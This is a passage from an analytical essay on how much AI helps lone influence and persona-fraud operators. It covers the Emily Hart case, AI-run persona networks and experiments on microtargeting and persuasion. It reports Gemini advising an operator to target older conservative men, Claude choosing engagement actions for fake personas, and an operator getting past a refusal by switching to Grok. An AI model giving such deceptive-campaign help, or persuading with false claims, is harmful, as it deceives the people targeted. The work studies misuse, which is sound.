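The study was also observational. The researchers knew which posts appeared in people's feeds but not which ones they read, and they had no data on Facebook or on the hacking of political figures. They suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

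The study supports the claim that attention is scarce better than it supports the claim that AI adds little. The Russian posts mostly reached the wrong people, and Eady and colleagues note that the results might have been different had other users seen them. If a model's strategic advice helped an operator reach undecided voters, it would address that weakness. However, the agency had plenty of staff and still failed to reach those voters.

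### The OrdinAIry People

The AI personas in Graphika's *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025) did have access to readers. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, found the network of more than 500 Telegram accounts in late 2024, and it was still active a year later. Its operators had used AI to invent ordinary people, such as Americans living near the Mexican border and Arab immigrants in the United States. A language model probably wrote their pro-Russian comments, which were in several languages. Some profiles accidentally included the prompt.

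The personas commented in other people's channels, so they did not need followers of their own. In December 2024, a channel about Latin American migration shared a video of a Peruvian police officer raiding a drug den dressed as the Grinch. Within minutes, the network had posted 28 indignant replies about American priorities, some of which mentioned Ukraine. It also left 45 comments about the Israel-Hamas war and American immigration policy under a skincare advertisement.

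Readers noticed the bots. One Russian user wrote, "I'm so fed up with the bots, where is the admin." Administrators deleted comments and banned accounts, and Graphika thinks this reduced the network's impact. But Graphika gives no figures for views or replies, so the network's reach is unknown. The complaints are also a biased sample, because readers who took a comment for a real person's had no reason to complain about bots.

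The network had solved the distribution problem, at least for a few minutes at a time, but failed because its comments made no sense where they appeared. This failure differs from the one Nimmo describes and is much easier to fix. A prompt telling the model to skip irrelevant posts would have prevented the Grinch episode.

Operators have been slow to make such improvements. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), which covered nine operations by Graphika's count, found that AI had made influence campaigns faster and larger while quality stayed low. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) described more than 300 accounts and other assets that promoted AI personas commenting on world affairs. A recurring pundit can build an audience, which a crowd of one-off commenters can't.

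### Where the argument fits badly

#### Money

Simon and Altay write about elections, but a fraudster can profit from deceiving far fewer people than it takes to swing a vote. Their condition for an effect, unmet demand or limited supply, also seems more likely to be met in fraud. Political falsehoods are plentiful, but a lonely person may want far more affectionate conversation than any human scammer has time to provide, and a model can supply it.

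Simon and Altay argue that people rarely adopt the politics of a long-term partner, so they probably won't adopt those of an AI companion either. This is a good point about votes, but people do give money to partners. Simon and Altay add that users of companion chatbots remain aware that they are talking to a machine, which may limit its influence, but a synthetic persona works by hiding that it is a machine.

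A defender of this view could answer that people are wary of strangers who ask for money, even in well-written messages, and that OpenAI's investigators still see the same scams as before. The first point is plausible, but the second is weak support because the same scam might bring in twice as much per hour with AI.

#### New operators

The argument also covers the supply of content but largely leaves out the supply of operators, which should grow as personas become cheaper to run. In Cyberwarcon's *Cheap Tricks, High-Impact* (2025), a speaker who found many AI campaigns "laughably bad" still thought AI was lowering the barrier to entry.

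Tang and Wikström, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed Xiaonan, who makes a living in this market. He runs six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers. He also sells his prompts and headlines, and said he had earned over $5,500 from TikTok in a single month. That money came from the platform rather than from deceived followers, so this isn't persona fraud, but it suggests that one person can win a lot of attention with cheap AI content.

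Defenders of this view would reply that attention is still limited, so newcomers mostly take it from one another. They could add that Xiaonan announced his earnings in a tutorial, and that people who sell a method have an incentive to make it sound profitable.

#### Conversations and agents

The 2023 paper appeared before models could run an account for days or keep up a long exchange as well as they can now. The 2025 version addresses conversation mostly by arguing that it is hard to get people to take part. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) offers some support for this. It reports on two survey experiments in which persuading a voter cost an estimated $48 to $75 with a chatbot, against $100 with traditional methods, but the traditional methods were still easier to scale.

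Simon and Altay also suggest that models persuade mainly by offering facts, which would make them less useful to liars. Experiments described in a Science commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, have weakened this argument. Researchers checked more than 460,000 claims that models made while trying to persuade people, and between 15% and 40% were probably false, depending on the model.

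Distribution is less of a barrier for anyone willing to pay. NATO StratCom COE bought ready-made fake advertising accounts for Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and judged this kind of manipulation feasible at relatively low cost. Defenders of this view can fairly answer that operators could buy such accounts without AI, so the benefit isn't uplift from AI.

That answer doesn't work when good writing is what gets the material distributed. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Huo Jingnan describes an Iranian operation that invented seven authors and placed almost 100 articles, many with small news outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said a similar operation would have "struggled a lot more" with this a few years ago. AI helped the operation benefit from readers' trust in the outlets, though it could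 not make the invented authors themselves trustworthy. But at least one of those authors posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anybody can publish without prior review.

### What would count against it

Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, the change would have shown up in gaps between polls and results or in unusual patterns of voter engagement. This test works for the catastrophe that some people predicted in 2023, but it is far too coarse to measure a lone operator's effect, since no poll would detect 500 changed minds.

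A better test would follow new personas from their first post, some run with a model and some run by similar people without one. If the personas run with a model attracted clearly more real followers or people who paid, for the same hours and spending, attention would be less of a limit than sceptics believe. If they posted ten times as much but ended up with the same audience, the sceptics would be right. For fraud, a sharp rise in losses among speakers of languages that scammers used to neglect would count against the sceptics' view, unless the scammers had hired translators.

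### Where the two views part

Both sides agree that AI cuts the cost of content. They disagree on five points, and evidence exists on each.

| Disputed point | People who expect large uplift | People who expect small uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Whether strategic advice improves decisions | A model helps a novice choose a better audience, price and schedule | Free guides contain much of the same advice, and operators may ignore it |
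| Whether targeting pays | A model can cheaply fit each message to its reader | Tailored messages hardly beat generic ones, and reaching the reader costs as much as before |
| Whether content changes minds outside the laboratory | Many personas that agree with one another change what people think is normal | Most posts reach nobody, or reach people who already agree |
| Whether automated conversation raises takings | One operator can keep thousands of targets talking at once | Targets stay as wary as before, and the model mainly saves typing |
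| Whether real cases show reach | Small operations are starting to find real audiences | Most of the operations that investigators expose had almost no audience |

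## Whether strategic advice changes what an operator achieves

The best-known example of an operator asking a language model which audience to target is Emily Hart, a synthetic Instagram persona presented as a blonde nurse who loved beer, guns and Donald Trump.

### The Emily Hart case

The operator is a 22-year-old medical student in northern India who calls himself Sam. EJ Dickson told his story in WIRED in April 2026, and Sam later gave his own version on the KQED podcast *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1*. He wanted money for travel, protein powder and a possible move to the United States. A part-time job would have paid about $100 a month for four hours' work a day. He had already tried fitness coaching, drop shipping and selling study notes.

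He then began posting AI-generated pictures of attractive women, but few people noticed them, so he asked Google's Gemini for advice. Moneywise's *An Indian med student says he used AI* quotes the transcript, which he later gave to WIRED. Gemini wrote that a generic "hot girl" would be "competing with a million other models". It listed a few ways to stand out and recommended the "MAGA/conservative niche", meaning supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement. It called this a "cheat code", on the grounds that older conservative men in the United States often have "higher disposable income" and are "more loyal".

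Emily's posts showed her ice fishing in a bikini and firing rifles, with captions against abortion and immigration. The persona had more than 10,000 followers within a month, according to ThePrint's *How an Indian med student made MAGA dream girl Emily Hart* (2026). Sam sent followers to Fanvue, a subscription site that allows AI-generated models, and sold T-shirts that mocked Democrats. He says he made a few thousand dollars a month from 30 to 60 minutes of work a day. He also tried a liberal version of Emily, but it failed. Instagram removed Emily's account in February for "fraudulent" activity, though her Facebook page was still up in April. Sam has gone back to his studies.

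Google did not deny that the exchange took place. It told WIRED that it designs Gemini to give politically neutral answers. In a statement to The Daily Beast for *Scammer Dupes ‘Dumb’ MAGA Men With AI Model*, it added that the user had asked Gemini for ways to reach people with particular political views, and that Gemini had "responded accordingly". If that is right, Sam brought up politics first and Gemini developed an idea he already had. The widely quoted lines don't show whether he did, because they all come from Gemini's replies.

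### How much rests on Sam's word

The account, its posts and the ban were real. The transcript is good evidence of what Gemini wrote, although Sam supplied it. The only evidence for the money is his own estimate.

His viewing figures are inconsistent. He told WIRED that every video got at least three million views. He told KQED that his videos normally got 200 or 300 views, and that inserting a split-second swimsuit picture raised this to between 10,000 and 50,000. In the same interview he claimed 20 million views in about a week. ThePrint quotes a sceptic on X who said the account had 3,800 followers and a few hundred likes per post. The sceptic may have been looking at the Facebook page, since Instagram had removed his account two months earlier.

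Moneywise reports that the account lasted about a year, but in the other reports it started in January and ended in February. If those are right, "a few thousand dollars a month" probably comes to less than $10,000 in total. Some of that money may not have come from persona fraud, because Sam says he told paying subscribers that Emily was artificial and that several replied that they didn't care. OECD's *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026) nonetheless lists the case as causing financial harm.

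Sam used the same tools to create a liberal persona, which failed. He explains the difference by saying that conservatives are "dumb", but he may have put less work into the liberal persona, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the audience. Dickson describes her as generic, a woman with dyed red hair and a nose ring who posted selfies with coffee in Brooklyn, and says that Sam hadn't developed her as fully as Emily. He was also busy with Emily by then.

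The case is also subject to selection bias. Dickson was looking into the many AI-generated conservative women and wrote about one whose creator had a good story and was willing to tell it. Other people may have asked Gemini the same question, followed the same advice and earned nothing, and reporters would have had no reason to interview them. The case shows that an operator can take a model's advice and then do well, but not how often that happens.

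### What he would have done without Gemini

Sam's interview with KQED suggests that Gemini helped him less than the phrase "cheat code" implies. Before he started, he had seen an AI-generated blonde soldier on Instagram who posed with Trump and had an enormous following, and he "wanted to create that." The description fits Jessica Foster, a persona whose account gained over a million followers in just over four months. He also had his own reason for choosing Americans, which was that they tip.

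The order of events also matters, and the two accounts differ on it. In Moneywise's version, Gemini proposed the conservative niche and Sam then invented Emily. In the podcast, Emily began as an ordinary nurse with no politics, and her first four or five messages came from Trump supporters in their sixties and seventies. Gemini then advised making her a MAGA girl. If the podcast's order is right, Emily was already attracting this audience before Gemini recommended it.

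The niche was also already known. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that in 2024 somebody used photographs of real European influencers to create fake Trump supporters. An operator who watched Instagram every day, had seen a rival succeed and received messages from elderly conservatives would probably have found the niche without advice in a few weeks.

Gemini's advice may still have mattered. After seeing the soldier, Sam first tried to make an Indian version of her, so a successful example hadn't been enough to lead him to the right audience. He had also dropped several earlier schemes, and might have dropped this one after another failure. Gemini also gave him Emily's name and background and told him that followers would need a personality to connect with. This may have helped him more than the choice of niche, but nobody can tell from one persona.

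### How Macedonians found the same audience in 2016

A decade earlier, young people in the Macedonian town of Veles found an audience of American conservatives without help from a language model. They ran websites and Facebook pages full of false political news and earned money from the advertisements. They had to make the same choice of audience, although their websites and pages were not synthetic personas.

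Fake news operators settled on Trump by trial and error. The Week's *A lot of your fake Donald Trump news is coming from millennials* reports that they first tried Bernie Sanders and other left-leaning material. One teenager planned to switch to sport if Trump lost. Hughes and Waismel-Manor's *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election* similarly describes some operators who started with health and celebrity pages, found that politics paid better, and then ran advertisements against both candidates. The advertisements against Hillary Clinton spread further and earned more.

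In 2018, Hughes interviewed nine people in Veles, three of whom made false news. Each of the three reported about €1,000 a month in extra income, in a town where the average wage was $380. Locals said that six residents had made over a million dollars in 2016. Few of the operators spoke English well, so they copied articles from American sites, which also made their pages sound American.

Hughes and Waismel-Manor also mention Jestin Coler, an American Democrat who made a fortune from false stories about Clinton. He had also tried writing for liberals, but they didn't fall for the stories. Coler, the Macedonians and Sam all say they tried both sides and did better with conservatives. These accounts are self-reported, and none of the operators ran a fair test, but they suggest that an operator with some patience could find this audience without help.

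The people of Veles had some outside help, however. OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018) found that partisan American writers had been involved, including a Republican candidate for Nevada's state assembly. An American partisan could have told a Macedonian teenager which audience to choose just as well as Gemini could.

### Courses that sell the answer

Many of the operators in Veles had also paid for lessons. Mirko Ceselkoski, a self-taught marketer, had been teaching locals since 2011. Hughes and Waismel-Manor took the online version of his course, which cost them $797.

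Students begin with a subject that is already popular and narrow it down, from health to diabetes, or from politics to one politician. They list ten competing pages, "spy" on them every day, and spend up to $10 a day on advertisements to see which versions people share. To reach Trump supporters, Ceselkoski recommended targeting veterans and their families. These methods are for choosing whom to address, whereas experiments on microtargeting mostly test how to word a message for people the sender has already chosen.

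Gemini's answer to Sam was a much shorter version of the same lesson, and it cost far less. The course fee is about two months' average pay in Veles, and one young woman there was still saving the €500 she needed to take it. A free model would have let her start at once, so it helps people who can't afford the course but not those who have already taken it.

By 2026 she would have had other cheap sources of advice. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* reports that creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines learn the trade from YouTube influencers and from guides sold on Telegram. Platforms also pay for posts that go viral, and 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* finds that social media companies fund almost all of this business. An operator paid by the view can tell from the payments which audiences bring in money.

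A course in Sri Lanka combined human advice on strategy with instruction in using AI to make posts. *Hate for profit* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, traced 128 Facebook pages and groups to a network there. Together they had 1.6 million followers and members, and most posted against immigration to Britain. The man who appeared to run the network also sold online training. His videos taught students how to pick a target audience and said that political niches go viral fastest. He then demonstrated how to use ChatGPT to find news stories and make posts about them.

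The strategy came from the teacher, Geeth Sooriyapura, while the model supplied topics and content. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) reports that he told reporters he targets "old people" because they "don't like immigrants". IBTimes UK's *The Rise of AI-Generated Hate* puts his earnings at $300,000, but he sells a course in making money, so he has an incentive to encourage a high figure.

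The pages grew even though they were full of mistakes, such as "fallow" for "follow". This suggests that fluent English mattered less than a well-chosen audience and striking pictures. Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) makes a similar point about a Pakistani man who ran a Facebook page called Britain Today. AI tools now let people make viral posts in a language they don't speak. Neither investigation can separate the effect of the audience from that of the pictures.

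### What saved trials are worth

If an operator could find the audience without advice, the advice saves only the time the search would have taken. A simple calculation can estimate that time.

Suppose only one of n niches is any good, and the operator has no idea which. If they try the niches one at a time without repeating any, the good one is equally likely to come at any position, so they need (1 + 2 + … + n) / n = (n + 1) / 2 tries on average. With ten niches, that is 5.5 tries, compared with one if they have perfect advice.

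If the advice is right with probability p, and the operator searches the remaining niches whenever it is wrong, the average number of tries becomes 1 + (1 − p) × n / 2. The table assumes three weeks per try, the time Sam says he needed to get his first 1,000 followers.

| Niches | Average tries without advice | Weeks saved if advice is always right | Weeks saved if advice is right 60% of the time |
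|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 28.5 | 16.5 |

With ten niches, perfect advice saves an operator about three months. The invented persona described earlier clears $2,000 over four months, or $500 a month, so the time saved is worth around $1,500. That is a useful sum, but the operator gains it only once, because repeating the advice does not help after they know which niche works.

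The saving is even smaller if the operator has a hunch, can copy a rival, or has more than one good niche to find. With two good niches among ten instead of one, the average search takes 3.7 tries rather than 5.5.

Advice is also less valuable when content is cheap to produce. An operator who uses a model to run five personas at once can test half of the ten niches in the first three weeks and the rest in the next three. The average search then takes four and a half weeks, and perfect advice saves only a week and a half. If AI makes personas nearly free to run, advice about audiences should therefore matter less, at least for operators who are willing to experiment.

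The calculation changes for operators who give up. Suppose only one of ten niches is good, and each operator tries three before quitting. Without advice, 30% find the good one. With advice that is right 60% of the time, about 69% do. The extra operators who succeed would otherwise have earned nothing, so they owe all their earnings to the advice. Sam may have been one of them, given how many schemes he had already abandoned.

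None of this accounts for how many operators may get the same advice. Gemini can give the same tip to a thousand students in an afternoon. They would then compete for the same elderly men, and the tip would soon stop being an advantage. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI has already helped such accounts multiply.

### Trials of AI business advice

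No published experiment has given fraudsters an AI adviser and measured how much money they made. The closest is a trial with legitimate business owners in Kenya, which Otis and colleagues describe in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*.

Researchers randomly assigned 640 small business owners to receive either a standard business guide or an AI mentor, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that they could ask for advice over WhatsApp. The researchers then tracked all the owners' revenues and profits for several months.

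On average, the AI mentor had no detectable effect on how well the businesses did. But owners whose businesses were already doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the mentor, while owners whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out.

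The comparison is useful for judging strategic advice in general because the control group had a guide, so it measures what the model adds to cheap help that people could get anyway. The model added very little for the typical owner, which supports the expectation of small uplift. The result also goes against the common idea that AI helps beginners most, since the weaker owners may have been better off with the guide.

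Sam looks more like one of the stronger owners. Dickson said that only somebody with a real interest in American culture could have pulled off Sam's scheme. Sam knew enough to recognise good advice and to turn the suggestion of a "conservative niche" into details such as ice fishing and the right brand of beer. Someone who knew little about American culture might have followed the same advice and produced something absurd.

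Some of the Kenyan results may not carry over to personas. A persona operator can switch to richer targets on another continent within hours, which a woman with a food stall can't do, and can find out within days whether an idea is working. The mentor in Kenya could only give advice, whereas a model today can also write the operator's posts, so poor execution should be less of an obstacle. A current model would probably also give better advice than GPT-4.

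A newer experiment found more benefit from AI's help with ideas. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble real product-development problems to solve, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it. This fits the claim that one person can now do a team's work, but expert judges scored the proposals and nobody had to sell anything. In the Kenya study, where results depended on customers, there was no average gain.

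Fraud also differs from both experiments because a fake persona that grows attracts the platform's attention, whereas a shop that grows on good advice keeps its customers. The persona Emily lasted about a month after becoming popular. Advice that raises an operator's income can also get the persona banned sooner, and no trial with honest businesses can measure that effect.

### Models that make the decisions

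Some operators have gone beyond asking for advice and let the model choose what their personas do. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X for clients with different political aims. The operators used Claude to write comments and to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, based on the persona's politics and the client's interests.

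Any competent human assistant could make one of these small decisions, but making them all day for 100 personas would take many people, so Claude seems to have saved a lot of labour. The case is weaker evidence that the decisions were better. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, and none of their posts went viral, though Anthropic thought the operator wanted steady engagement more than viral posts. Nobody ran the same personas with a simple rule, such as "like everything that mentions the client", to test whether Claude's judgement improved the results. The clients had presumably decided what to promote before Claude was involved.

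In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. Later in October, the same user asked it to edit a progress report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without a plan from ChatGPT. OpenAI, which published the case in February 2026, found matching posts online that had attracted little attention.

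This case doesn't show that refusing is pointless, because the user was not a lone operator. The reports he wanted edited described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and an organisation of that size can write its own plan. A student with no colleagues has fewer alternatives, although they can usually try another chatbot. ChatGPT's plan might also have been better than the one the campaign used, in which case the refusal did some good that nobody can observe.

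### Why marketing advice is hard to refuse

ChatGPT could recognise the request about Takaichi because the user described a covert operation against a named politician. Sam asked which audience has money to spend and isn't already swamped with offers, which many honest people ask and a marketing consultant would answer. His plan was deceptive because followers wouldn't know Emily was artificial, but he could get an answer without mentioning that.

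Even telling Gemini that the woman was AI-generated wouldn't have shown whether the operator was honest, because Fanvue allows artificial models and Instagram permits AI images if they are labelled. An honest operator and a dishonest one could ask for the same advice about the same pictures and differ only in whether they labelled them. Hughes and Waismel-Manor had the same difficulty with Ceselkoski's course, which they could not tell from any other internet marketing course apart from a few references to the 2016 election.

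There is still a case for refusing. A user wanted to earn money from pictures of a woman who didn't exist, and Gemini recommended older men as the audience because they had money and were loyal. A careful human adviser would at least have asked whether the men would know she wasn't real. People who need to be told which audience to choose are also likely to be beginners, who are the most likely to give up when they don't get an answer. Refusing prevents some harm if it stops even a few of them, although more determined operators would continue regardless.

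However, refusals would mostly affect honest people. Suppose that one in every 1,000 questions about choosing an audience comes from someone who plans to deceive that audience, and that a filter blocks 80% of those questions and 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 questions, it would block 80 from deceivers and 1,998 from honest users, or about 25 from honest users for each one from a deceiver. These numbers are invented, but a filter will stop many more honest users than deceivers whenever deceivers are rare and their questions look ordinary.

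The deceivers could also ask again in different words, or ask another model. When Gemini later wouldn't make explicit pictures of Emily, Sam made them with Grok, a rival model, and the refusal seems to have hindered him very little. Refusing is also politically difficult, because a model that helped people reach liberals but not conservatives would be biased. Google's insistence on neutrality suggests that the company is well aware of this.

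Refusing ordinary questions about audiences seems to do more harm than good. It would be better to refuse when a user says that the audience must not find out, as the user in the Takaichi case did, or asks for help avoiding an AI label. Few honest users would do either. In cases like Sam's, a model could give the advice and add that the platform requires a label on the pictures. Sam might well have ignored the reminder, but it would not have hindered honest users, and he says he was uneasy enough about deceiving people to tell his paying subscribers the truth.

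## Whether tailoring messages to an audience pays

Gemini advised Sam on which audience to choose. The next step is microtargeting, which means fitting the message to each reader. A language model can rewrite an argument for a retired teacher and again for a young father within seconds. If these tailored versions work much better than one message for everybody, a lone operator can now do what used to take a campaign's staff and data.

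### How the experiments work

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 people in the United States for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. They then assigned each person at random to one of four groups. Three groups read an argument of about 200 words written by OpenAI's GPT-4, and the fourth read nothing.

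| Group | What GPT-4 knew about the reader | Average effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored | One to nine true facts | 4.83 |
| Generic | Nothing | 6.20 |
| Mismatched | One to nine false facts | 3.12 |
| Control | No message | Baseline |

Everyone then answered five questions about one of four policies, such as sanctions on China. Messages were assigned at random, so the groups were alike on average and differences in their answers came from the messages. The effect is the difference from the control group's average, so if support averages 50 out of 100 without a message and 55 with one, the effect is five points. Comparing against the mismatched group tests whether any benefit comes from the fit with the reader, since tailored prose might differ from generic prose in other ways.

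The tailored messages did no better than the generic ones. They did 1.4 points worse, but that gap could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23), and the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3.6 points from tailoring to a gain of about 0.8. On two of the four issues, China sanctions and support for NATO, the tailored messages did clearly worse. Each extra fact about the reader added only 0.13 points, which could also be chance. Messages mismatched to the reader did 3.1 points worse than generic ones (P = 0.016).

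GPT-4 may have written for stereotypes, since a model told only that someone is a religious Republican can easily produce a caricature of what such people want to hear. Readers of the tailored messages were also three points more likely to think an AI had written them. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed with the two critics that better models or other methods might still make personalisation work.

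### Experiments that found a benefit

Tappin and colleagues (2023) did find a substantial benefit, but without using a language model. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes their method. They showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, and trained a statistical model on the responses to predict which advertisement would work on whom. They then randomly assigned over 5,000 new people to a control group, a random advertisement, the advertisement that had done best overall, or the one the model picked for them.

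The model's picks were about 70% more persuasive than the best single advertisement, but both effects were small. If the best advertisement moves people by two points, the targeted one moves them by 3.4. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, reports that targeting more than doubled the effect on immigration, so it must have done much less for the other policy, basic income. In a second experiment, where the campaign could also choose different issues for different people, targeting did no better than showing everyone one well-tested advertisement, though it clearly beat untested ones.

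Picking an advertisement by one trait, such as party, worked as well as using several, so the model required very little personal data. But it required the reactions of 23,000 people, which a lone operator doesn't have and a chatbot can only estimate.

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) matched messages to personality instead. In four studies, British participants rated how persuasive they found ten political advertisements, from 1 to 5. They also took a test of "openness to experience", roughly how much a person likes novelty. Two studies used real Facebook advertisements. In the other two, GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten each advertisement to suit people high or low in openness.

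| Advertisements | Participants | Fall in rating per standard deviation of mismatch (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Real, first study | 440 | 0.07 (0.05 to 0.09) |
| Real, second study | 804 | 0.08 (0.07 to 0.10) |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | about 800 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02) |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | about 800 | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.04) |

Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small but argue that they add up. By their estimate, matching would "persuade" 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But they count anyone who rates the advertisement above the middle of the scale as persuaded, and someone can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their mind. Stafford looked at the same data in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* and found that the differences between advertisements, and between the people rating them, were far larger than the effect of a match.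 An operator would therefore gain more from finding a better advertisement than from tailoring a mediocre one to each reader.

The studies also had no generic version for comparison, so they show that matched messages beat mismatched ones, but not that they beat a good generic message. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, the tailored messages scored 1.7 points above the mismatched ones but below the generic ones. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) later found that a pop-up warning did not remove the advantage of matched advertisements.

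#### The 81% figure

The most widely quoted number in this field comes from Salvi and colleagues, who had 820 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. Some of the human and AI opponents received basic personal information about the participant. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of their 2025 paper, reports that GPT-4 with this information raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by 81.7% (95% interval 26.3% to 161.4%). The published version gives 81.2%.

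Those odds are relative to a human opponent without the information. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) is one of the works that instead cite the figure as the gain over an AI without personal data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3% over a human, which could be due to chance (P = 0.31). Dividing one result by the other (1.817 / 1.213) suggests that personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 50%, but the interval around the 81.7% does not apply to that estimate.

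An 81.7% rise in the odds also means a smaller rise in the share of people who move towards their opponent's view. If a third of people would have moved towards a human opponent's view, the odds are one to two. Raising those odds by 81.7% brings the share to about 48%, which is 14 or 15 more people in every 100.

GPT-3, ChatGPT's early models and GPT-4 are now outdated, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do. They do show that whether tailoring helps depends heavily on what the tailored messages are compared with.

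### What the Levers study found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared personalisation with other ways to make a model more persuasive. The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Control groups had no such conversation.

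The researchers varied four main things:

- **The model's size.** The smallest had half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced models of early 2025.
- **Post-training**, which is further training after a model has learned from a large body of text. In one method, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In another, a second model, called a reward model, studied 56,283 conversations. It then scored at least 12 possible replies at every turn and picked the one most likely to persuade.
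- **The prompt.** Each model received one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values or to use plenty of facts and evidence. The basic prompt just told it to be as persuasive as possible.
- **Personalisation.** In the simplest method, the prompt included the participant's starting view and their reasons for it. The other two also used facts such as age, party and ideology, either to train the model or to help the reward model choose replies.

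Personalisation helped slightly, adding 0.43 points on average, and no method in any experiment added more than one point. The last column of the table is a judgement about what a lone operator could do.

| Change | Gain in points (95% interval where available) | Within a lone operator's reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) | Yes, with facts about the target |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) | Only by switching to a larger model |
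| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | Yes, with a sentence or two |
| Reward model on open-weight models | 2.32 | Hard, because it needs thousands of scored conversations |
| Reward model on commercial models | 0.63 | Hard, for the same reason |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | Yes, by using the newer version |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 | Yes, if the target replies |

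An operator would thus gain about five times as much from telling the model to use facts as from giving it a profile of the target. Both are easy to add to a prompt, but collecting the profile takes work. Switching from the older GPT-4o to the newer version, which OpenAI had already improved, helped even more.

The prompt that told models to appeal to the person's moral values, a form of tailoring that campaign advisers often recommend, did worse than the basic prompt. The most persuasive conversations had the most factual claims, and each claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. The claims didn't have to be true. The newer GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other prompts. But when the researchers told one model to make up its evidence, it persuaded people no better than before.

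Personalisation may have a slightly larger effect in conversation than 0.43 points, because the comparison group also got some of it. A model without a profile can still tailor its replies to what the person types. The experiments measured what the profile added to that, and in the simplest method the profile mostly held things a participant would say in the first few messages anyway.

The finding is also consistent with the earlier null result. A true benefit of 0.43 points lies well within the range that Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment left open, and their sample was too small to detect it.

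### Newer models

Models from late 2025 persuade people better than those in the early experiments, but tailoring doesn't seem to be the reason. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least. Conversations with four of the models raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 points on average (standard error 0.9), while a campaign video raised it by 13.5 points (standard error 1.3). The comparison somewhat favours the models, since a conversation takes longer than a video of a minute or less.

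Chen and colleagues also tested the Levers study's prompt, which tells the model to use facts and evidence, and found no benefit overall. The prompt reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and slightly increased Claude's and Grok's. An operator who copied this prompt, the best from 2025, could therefore end up with a less persuasive model.

They then used a language model to identify the strategies in the transcripts and estimated how strongly each was associated with persuasion. The estimate was 0.082 for tailored messages (interval 0.041 to 0.124) and 0.379 for calls to action. These estimates are correlational because the strategies were not randomly assigned. A model is more likely to ask for action once a person has started to agree, so the agreement may have caused the call to action. Similarly, people who say more about themselves give the model more material for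 tailoring and may also be more open to persuasion.

### Why the results disagree

Researchers disagree mostly because they compare tailoring with different things. Harukawa (2021) trained an algorithm to choose among five real advertisements against Joe Biden. Among people with no party who had not yet voted, its choices raised dislike of Biden by 8.7 points and cut the intention to vote for him by 7.1, compared with a random advertisement. The effect is large, but some of the five advertisements were probably weak, and an operator who showed everyone the strongest one might have got much of the benefit. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review, concludes that microtargeted messages rarely beat the single most persuasive message, though it warns that its averages need caution because the studies differ so much.

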